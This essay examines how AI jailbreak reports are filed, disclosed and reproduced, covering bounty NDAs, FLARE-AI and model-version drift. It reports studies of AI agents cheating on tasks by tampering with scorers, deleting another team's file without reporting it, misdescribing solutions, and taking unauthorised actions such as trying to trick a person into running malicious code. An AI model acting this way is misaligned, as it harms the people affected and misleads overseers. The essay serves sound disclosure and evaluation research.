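The frequency field is the main way a jailbreak report differs from an ordinary bug report. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about model outputs include statistics on how often the relevant prompts produce undesirable outputs. The developer then knows to expect some refusals, though the statistics mean little unless the tester also says who or what judged the outputs.

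Safe harbors matter for repeating a result as well as for finding one. Anyone who reruns a jailbreak is trying to get forbidden output, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A researcher who only wants to check another researcher's claim takes the same risk of losing an account or facing a legal threat, and gets less credit for the work.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released on July 1, 2026, turns this form into a website, ai-reports.org. The site asks the tester a few questions and shows only the fields that apply to the case. It then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. The tester can keep the file or choose who receives it, and the site doesn't store a central copy by default.

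Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. The forms had little in common. OpenAI's security form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers said they needed, such as the version and whether the tester used a website, an API or another company's product. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

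Among the experts, testers warned that a long form would put people off, while the organizations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six of up to 30 fields: who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. The steps to reproduce and the statistics are optional, so a tester can submit a complete report without giving others enough information to reproduce the flaw. This is reasonable for a member of the public who has seen a chatbot give dangerous advice, but a professional tester reporting a jailbreak should have no trouble providing both the steps and the statistics.

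Another optional field, the session identifier, may be the most useful one for hosted systems because the developer can use it to find the original exchange in its own logs. In the dispute over a screenshot, the developer could look up what the system received and produced instead of rerunning the prompt and hoping for the same answer. This works only if the developer still has the logs and is willing to check them, and outsiders have to accept its account of what they contain.

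FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, so a report can enter the same process as a software flaw. A Carnegie Mellon team for AI security incidents joins CERT/CC in reviewing it. McIlvenny says reports submitted this way can receive CVE identifiers, but she doesn't say whether a jailbreak would qualify.

Little evidence exists yet on how well the site works. It launched as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for details they couldn't supply. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the site leads to more reports or faster handling. Nobody has published how many reports the site has received, or how many flaws developers have reproduced from those reports.

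If the site succeeds, it could get too many reports. Security researchers warned the team that people might submit many reports of the same jailbreak in slightly different words, and suggested using software that detects similar meanings as well as exact matches. At the CVE Program's forum, people who process ordinary software reports were already complaining about duplicates, false positives and long AI-written submissions. A jailbreak report takes more work to check than most software reports, because checkers often have to try the jailbreak more than once.

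### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A good reporting form only helps if someone receives the reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that most companies offer no proper reporting channel, that existing channels impose excessive secrecy, and that developers grade the findings themselves. Both writers have firsthand experience of the problem and a stake in it. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that produces the leaderboard of jailbreak costs and tests models for developers and governments.

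According to an August 2026 essay, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before submitting anything. OpenAI's terms stated that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the program without express consent, "even resolved ones".

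Anthropic had very different terms for jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. Anyone could report one without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The program paid nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic set up the program after access to the model was reportedly suspended at the US government's direction because of its cyber abilities. They may be right, but Anthropic could also have judged that weapons information is more dangerous to release because no software patch can protect people against it. Whatever the reason, the cyber program shows that a leading developer can accept jailbreak reports on terms close to those for ordinary software vulnerabilities.

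Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google directed people to feedback buttons in its products. Users can label a single answer as unsafe but can't explain the method behind it, and Google doesn't acknowledge the report. Google considers a disclosure program unsuitable because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

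In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gave for model problems. The report included screenshots with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and the only response was an automated reply. This is one person's experience with one company, but it's a serious failure because the company apparently never asked for the information it would need to reproduce the attack.

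The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain this kind of silence. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. That would give companies a reason to avoid acknowledging reports, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it has influenced any particular case. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a company was silent for this reason or because it had too few staff to answer reports.

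The claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report is a little too strong. 0DIN, the Mozilla-backed bounty program, accepts reports about AI systems from many companies and coordinates with the vendors. FLARE-AI now offers a path to CERT/CC. But neither can make a developer respond, and a researcher who finds a way to get weapons instructions from a model may reasonably want to tell the company directly.

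### How secrecy stops others from repeating a result

Suppose a tester in one of these bounty programs reports a prompt that worked in 12 of 100 attempts. The developer tries it 20 times, gets only refusals and rejects the report. Even if both sides test the same system and the true rate is 12%, 20 attempts will all fail about 8% of the time. An independent lab could settle the dispute with a few hundred more attempts, but an NDA that covers prompts and findings prevents the tester from sharing the prompt with the lab. Users of the forum Hacker News similarly complained that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 have no recourse after a rejection.

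The same agreement also prevents others from checking a successful report. If the developer announces a fix, only the developer and the tester know what to retest, and the tester can't publish the result. Another company can't find out whether the attack works on its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn that company. Researchers who study success rates across the industry also miss these cases, which are probably among the most serious because the bounties pay people to find serious attacks.

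Some secrecy is justified. A working prompt for weapons instructions is dangerous in a way that most bug reports aren't, because any reader can paste it into a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to restrictions that never end and cover the whole finding. A traditional embargo lasts a few months, and the tester can still share details privately with other affected parties during that time.

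### Separating the summary from the dangerous material

They propose that an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. The NDA should also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

Software companies already divide their records in this way. The GitLab record publicly lists the type of flaw, the affected versions and the name of the person who found it. It also links to a technical description and an exploit, both marked as requiring permission. FLARE-AI is designed to split reports similarly, sending the public information to incident databases and the full technical details to developers.

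The public part of a jailbreak report could name the target system and the date, and describe the harm in general terms. It could also give the number of attempts and successes, who or what judged them, and whether the developer has confirmed and fixed the problem. The prompts, outputs and complete logs would go in the private part, so the public part wouldn't show readers how to carry out the jailbreak. The tester could also publish a hash of the private file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. An auditor who gets access years later could then confirm that the file is the original.

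Other people can't reproduce the result from the summary alone. They learn from it that there is something to repeat and what rate to expect, but they still need the private file and permission to run the test. If only the developer holds that file, outsiders are no better off than under the present agreements. MLCommons avoids this problem in its benchmark by letting approved auditors examine the attack prompts.

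Evidence of some failures cannot be kept even in a private file. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many places, even as evidence, and this can include AI-generated images. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material in its first step and directs testers who have found it to specialist authorities instead of accepting their reports. Child safety experts advised the team to allow a separate report that identifies the affected model but contains none of the evidence.

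### An independent clearing house

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025. It would route reports to everyone in the supply chain, including companies that build apps on someone else's model, and decide how long each embargo should last.

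The clearing house in the newer proposal would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identities it had verified. Outside specialists would help it decide whether the outputs are dangerous, and it would grade findings on the same scale for all developers. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a fixed-term embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

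Part of this already happens in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that. Gold Eagle, a separate US government program, deals with software vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) consider the official promises about it overblown.

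A clearing house for jailbreaks would be an obvious target for theft, because it would hold a large collection of working attacks, many of them not yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues mention this risk of centralizing reports, and it is one reason FLARE-AI stores none. Developers would also be funding bounties for reports that embarrass them, so the organization would need some protection against a funder that disliked its grades.

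The proposal also says little about retesting. Its specialists would judge whether an output is harmful, but that doesn't show how often the attack works or whether the developer's fix has stopped it. The promised figures on time to fix depend on both, so the clearing house would have to run each attack many times when it arrives, keep running it until the success rate falls, and know whether the developer had changed the system in between. With ordinary software, CERT/CC can leave much of this work to the vendors, because outsiders can usually check a fix.

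## The case for different rules for model behaviour

Outsiders can check a fix to ordinary software because an engineer has corrected specific lines of code. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line to correct, because whether a model refuses depends on billions of weights acting together. Its developer can't point to the few that produced a forbidden answer. Retraining the model or adding a filter can make that answer much less likely, but neither removes a defect the way a software patch does.

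Flaws are hard to count when there is no specific defect to point to. The 63 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's random search found in Grok 4.5 could be 63 flaws, a few weaknesses that many attacks exploit, or one poorly defended model. Anyone assigning each flaw an identifier has to choose between these descriptions, whereas in ordinary software the faulty code usually determines how many flaws there are.

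It is also unclear when a developer can close a report. Suppose a prompt worked in 12% of attempts before a repair and works in 1% afterwards. The repair has helped, but a persistent attacker can still get through, so somebody has to decide what rate counts as fixed. The same technique may also come back later with different wording.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may also need a separate defence from each company, because the models may have no code in common. An embargo that waits for the slowest company could last for years. A flaw in a shared code library is simpler to fix, since the library's maintainer can write one patch for every product that uses it. This is only a difference of degree, though, because CERT/CC already handles software flaws that several vendors must fix separately.

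These objections are strong against listing affected versions and calling a jailbreak "fixed", but weaker against telling the developer first. Private notice is worth the delay whenever the developer can do something useful before attackers find out, even if the underlying weakness remains. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly a developer can respond.

### Google's reason for leaving jailbreaks out

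In October 2025 Google opened a reward program for flaws in its AI products, but the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. In a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, Google says a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which it expects to need long-term work.

This is a reasonable argument against paying for each jailbreak. If fixing a known weakness takes a year of retraining, the fiftieth example of it adds little. Another difficulty is deciding which reports are new. Google's older scope table (Google, 2023) excluded issues the company already knew about and harmful answers that were already available online. A security engineer can usually tell whether two bug reports describe the same bug, but it is much harder to say whether Google "already knows" about a jailbreak that rewords a familiar trick. It may also take a chemist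 to judge whether an answer about chemical weapons goes beyond what is on the web.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, which suggests that repairs need not be slow. A developer could, for instance, have a model write many variations of the reported prompts and train the safeguard classifier to recognise them, without changing the main model. If that works, a report that reaches the developer before publication is valuable.

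Both sides can be right, since Google is talking about fixing the underlying weakness and its critics are talking about blocking attacks in the meantime. But the critics have the stronger argument about reporting. Even if the fix takes years, Google could block attacks sooner if outsiders had a way to explain their methods. The reply doesn't settle how long such blocks would hold against people who adapt their attacks.

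### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies software disclosure rules to some of its findings and different rules to the rest. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that meets three conditions. People must widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. The policy classifies most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards as behavioural flaws.

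| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Stolen data, universal jailbreaks, weaknesses tied to cyberattacks or biological weapons | Flattery, deception, poor handling of mental health, hate speech |
| Does the developer hear first? | Generally yes | Transluce decides case by case |
| Time limit before publication | Generally 60 days for publicly available systems, longer by agreement if the developer is making an effort | None set |

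For a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether secrecy would protect the public. The last factor is the best reason for having a second category. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, an embargo would mainly protect the developer's reputation, because attackers gain almost nothing from learning about the flaw, and customers who know about it can choose another product.

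Transluce also adapts the routine used for software to check whether a repair is general. It tries to give developers representative, reproducible examples, but it may hold back some attack prompts. If it has 50 prompts and shares 30, a developer could block exactly those 30 and report success. Transluce can use the other 20 to test whether the repair also stops attacks the developer hasn't seen.

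### Cases that are hard to place

Universal jailbreaks fall under security, but they don't all fit the definition, because some may have no specific fix. For example, a developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The same jailbreak could therefore meet all three conditions on a hosted service with a filter but fail the third on a downloaded model. Transluce can still withhold dangerous details in such cases under a separate exception.

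An outside tester often can't know whether a fix is feasible. The developer knows which filters it runs and how quickly it can retrain them. A tester who guesses wrong could give 60 days' notice of a flaw the developer can't fix, or publish one the developer could have blocked in a week.

Transluce sets no minimum success rate for "reproducible", so an evaluator and a developer could also disagree about whether a jailbreak that works once in 1,000 attempts qualifies.

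Transluce generally treats some harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as the sexual grooming of minors, as behavioural. A malicious user could exploit a model's weakness in these areas, and the developer might well be able to prevent that. Transluce's case-by-case approach allows it to notify the developer first, but the developer can't count on that notice as it could with a security vulnerability.

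### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued the standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during their evaluations.

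As Transluce describes it, this requires an evaluator to have a policy and follow it. Two evaluators could presumably both comply while drawing the line between security and behaviour in different places. The requirement is still useful, because a developer can find out in advance how an evaluator will treat a finding, and readers can check whether the evaluator followed its policy. There is a large exception, however, because Transluce warns that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own policy when a developer grants it special access.

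Deciding case by case also requires trust in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's independence rules have serious gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the rules can't remove the pressure on evaluators who hope a developer will invite them back. Bak-Coleman is criticising the conflict-of-interest rules, not requirement 5.4, but the two are connected because an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to delay an embarrassing finding. Transluce's policy sets no deadline for behavioural flaws to limit that delay.

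### Measuring failures that need no attacker

The software routine fits worst when a system fails without being attacked. In reward hacking, for example, an AI system exploits a loophole in its task instead of doing the task properly. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to training that rewards models for results, since exploiting a loophole can earn the same reward as doing the task properly. Keeping this behaviour secret from attackers would achieve little, and people who give work to AI agents mostly need to know how often it happens.

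On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures this among other hazards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. These are some of the results:

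| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. A 0.8% rate across all runs could mean that Astra cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or that it cheated in one run out of 125 on every scenario. In the first case, a customer could avoid one kind of task, but in the second they would have to watch for rare cheating everywhere.

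The small differences in the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which barely excludes Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0%, and that score is uncertain too. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

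Even a precise score applies only to the scenarios Gray Swan chose. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues that researchers should map what they can and cannot measure. The tracker can't show how often agents cheat in everyday use unless its 25 scenarios resemble the tasks people give them.

### What private test items do to replication

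Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. The worry is justified, because *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that some models searched online for published solutions. Public items also make it easier to tune a model or a prompt to the test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which covers models from 2025 and earlier, found that small prompt changes shifted the results enough to make such tests noisy and easy to game.

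Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, so readers can check the averages. They would need the items and the transcripts to check whether a scenario was fair or whether the judge correctly labelled a run as cheating.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes early results from a second, unfinished benchmark, on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan's benchmark has the two models tied at 4.1%. Both benchmarks could be accurate for their own tasks. Most of Fable's cheating in peralice's test came from two environments, so a different choice of tasks could easily have changed its score. But nobody outside Gray Swan can compare the two sets of items to find out why the results differ.

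The wording of the items could also matter. On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a model could score well on private items partly because they look like tests, and readers would be unable to tell.

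Outsiders can still write their own scenarios for the same behaviour and see whether the models rank in the same order. This is a demanding check, and when the results disagree, it doesn't show who made the mistake. It works better if the original evaluator explains what the test is for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state which risks they are testing and which contexts the results apply to. Gray Swan could go further by letting independent auditors examine the test items, as MLCommons does with its attack prompts, or by publishing old items when it replaces them.

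Secrecy also offers only limited protection. To test a hosted model, Gray Swan has to send the items to the developer's servers, so keeping them out of training data depends partly on how the developer handles its logs.

### A failure rate and a single transcript

Faisal describes a Gray Swan transcript in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The transcript establishes that the agent can fail in this way, even if a hundred later runs are clean, and it shows a developer what to repair. But a reader can't tell from it whether the agent fails this way in one run in five or one in 5,000.

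The UK's AI Security Institute produced both kinds of evidence in tests it reported in August 2026. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. The testers found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, according to *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

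Those figures give a failure rate of about 8% of runs, with a Wilson interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. Anthropic's agents took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's took two. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents fail more often, because a single bad run can contain many actions. A fair comparison would need the number of runs and failed runs for each company. OpenAI objected that the test settings didn't match normal use. That is a fair objection to applying the 8% to ordinary customers, but it doesn't cast doubt on the record of what the agents did.

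A rate can also mislead readers who don't know what it is a share of. Kouremetis found that agents passed 41.5% of the cybersecurity tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes and 15.4% of all runs. Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3% should be compared with the 15.4% instead, since it covers all logs and not just successful ones. The gap is still very large, so the choice of denominator explains only a small part of it.

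Collections of incidents can't give a failure rate because they don't count the total number of agent runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, labelled "Reports, not verified events." An AI classifier sorted them and rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe. That is a share of the complaints people chose to post, so it could change even if agents' behaviour didn't. The collection is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a fixed set of scenarios might miss.

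Transcripts can also expose mistakes in a rate. When peralice first skimmed the runs the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On a closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code. Someone who saw only the descriptions might have removed correct verdicts and published a rate that was too low.

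This kind of reading can be a large project when an incident is complicated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in API credits. It was possible only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and let the investigators in.

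## Can a later reader identify and retest the system that was attacked?

METR read the developer's own transcripts, but few others who want to check a report can. Most have only the model name the tester wrote down, and that name often no longer refers to the same system.

### What a model name fixes

A snapshot is a supposedly fixed version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name. An alias is a name whose underlying version can change. Readers can no longer tell the two apart by looking for a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version of that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot, the undated name gpt-6-astra. The word "snapshot" is also unreliable. OpenAI's *Changelog* uses it for chat-latest, although OpenAI changed the model behind that name four times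 between June 24 and November 24, 2026.

Google says its stable models "usually don't change", but it replaces the model behind the alias gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. A tester who uses an alias should therefore record which version it pointed to on the day of the test. Anthropic's programming interface (API) has a request for looking up the version behind an alias, described in *Get a Model*.

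Even a true snapshot keeps only part of the target system constant. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. This is a large exception for jailbreak reports, because often a classifier stops the attack. The developer can block a reported jailbreak, or accidentally unblock an old one, without changing the model's ID, weights or configuration.

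OpenAI has changed systems under unchanged names too. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in how both models received images. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who used an image-based jailbreak in those first three days attacked a different system from the one now available under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a broader change in May, when the company updated the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers in both ChatGPT and the API.

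### Changes that users can't see

OpenAI announced those changes, but companies don't announce every change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI models, and users weren't told when this happened. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported, and soon decided to make it visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes longer. While the safeguard was hidden, a tester who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had reduced it.

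Other changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. So two people using the same model name at the same minute could have had their requests handled differently.

The settings that once helped testers reproduce a result are also disappearing. OpenAI never guaranteed identical answers, even when the seed and the backend fingerprint matched. A customer's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model in the API version dated October 21,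 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Testers of these systems can only write "default" and give the date.

They should also check which model answered each attempt. If a Claude classifier blocks a message and a fallback model answers, later turns in that conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic warns that those later answers lack the usual handoff marker, although each response still includes the name of the model that wrote it.

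### The same model in a chat product

Testers mostly use the API because it is easier to automate, while the public mostly uses chat products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested seven systems both ways on nine ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat products. For comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. The systems' ranking also changed, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the two sets of ranks.

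Safety behaviour can also depend on whether a model is used through the API or a consumer product. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), four models gave a "medical directive" in all 30 runs through both the API and the text product. In the voice product, Claude and Gemini did so in 25 runs, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and behaviour was worse in the chat product. A reader therefore can't correct an API result by assuming that the chat product is always safer.

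Random variation doesn't explain such gaps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) measured how similar answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Repeated API answers scored 0.80 against each other and repeated chat answers 0.86, but API answers scored only 0.63 against chat answers. None of these four studies measured jailbreaks, so the size of the effect on jailbreak success rates is unknown. A report should still name the product that was attacked, and it shouldn't claim a jailbreak of the app if the attack was run only on the API.

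### When the name stops working

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It scheduled the original GPT-5 and o3 snapshots to shut down on December 11, 2026. Google also deactivates retired models permanently.

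A 60-day embargo can take up an entire 60-day retirement notice period, so the public might first read about an attack on the day the model is withdrawn. Academic publishing is even slower. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that peer review alone may take up much of a commercial model's life, and asks publishers to add a standard field for the model version and query date. In an extreme case, the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants studied in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) a month after the measurements.

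The same study also withdrew an earlier finding that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible. Its software had a time limit, and models that reason at length before answering may have exceeded it. Anyone retesting a jailbreak should save the exact error, because a timeout can look like a retired model or a refusal.

Retiring a model can also leave a dispute unresolved. Chouldechova and colleagues described two judges that disagreed about whether an attack worked better on Claude Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic retired 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025. Someone with a better judge can rescore any saved answers, but customers can't collect new answers from the model through Anthropic. The company has committed to keeping the weights of retired models and hopes to reopen access one day. A full retest would also need the old classifiers and system prompts.

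Retired models aren't the main reason that replications fail, though. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Most of the obstacles were familiar ones, such as missing files and incomplete documentation. Model retirement was the only one specific to commercial models.

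### How outsiders detect a change

Interest in monitoring models grew out of a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially within months, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) recounts. But they compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks the harder question of whether a name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 still refers to the configuration that someone evaluated earlier.

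*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts at two times, then tests whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. Answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, so only a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of a change.

A cheaper successor comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the likeliest next tokens. These numbers contain more information than the one token that the software picks, but they fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. The method handles this as follows:

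1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities. Repeat this N times in each of the two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
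5. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups many times, and recalculate S each time. The share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one is the *p*-value.

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before, and −0.8, −1.0 and −3.1 after. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so their mean, S, is 0.2. If only three of 1,000 shuffles produce an S that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the system has probably changed.

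Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Some alterations were tiny, such as one extra training step. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
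| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the price.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers reach a particular model from a particular provider. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that other companies hosted. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but wouldn't give details.

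Only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities, but the 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, like "Queens" and "New York City" in Horace He's experiment. At temperature zero, a small change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now gives only one. Checking five such prompts three times each gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Within 23 days, the method flagged lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

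### What these tests can miss

Both of the cheap methods are hard to use on the newest commercial models. OpenAI provides no log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and neither Astra nor recent Claude models let the tester set the temperature to zero. Model Equality Testing can still be used because it needs only ordinary answers, though it misses many small changes. It is expensive for someone who checks hundreds of endpoints every hour, but cost is less of a problem for a tester who needs one comparison. A comparison of the size Chauvin and colleagues used would cost about $1.30 at Astra's prices, plus the cost of the model's reasoning.

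A safeguard classifier is harder to monitor for changes. A filter that blocks only dangerous requests should not change the answer to "x", so a developer could replace the entire filter without affecting the log probabilities. To detect the replacement, a tester needs reference prompts similar to those the filter blocks, such as permitted questions on the same subject as the forbidden one. Conversely, a test can correctly detect a change that has no effect on the jailbreak.

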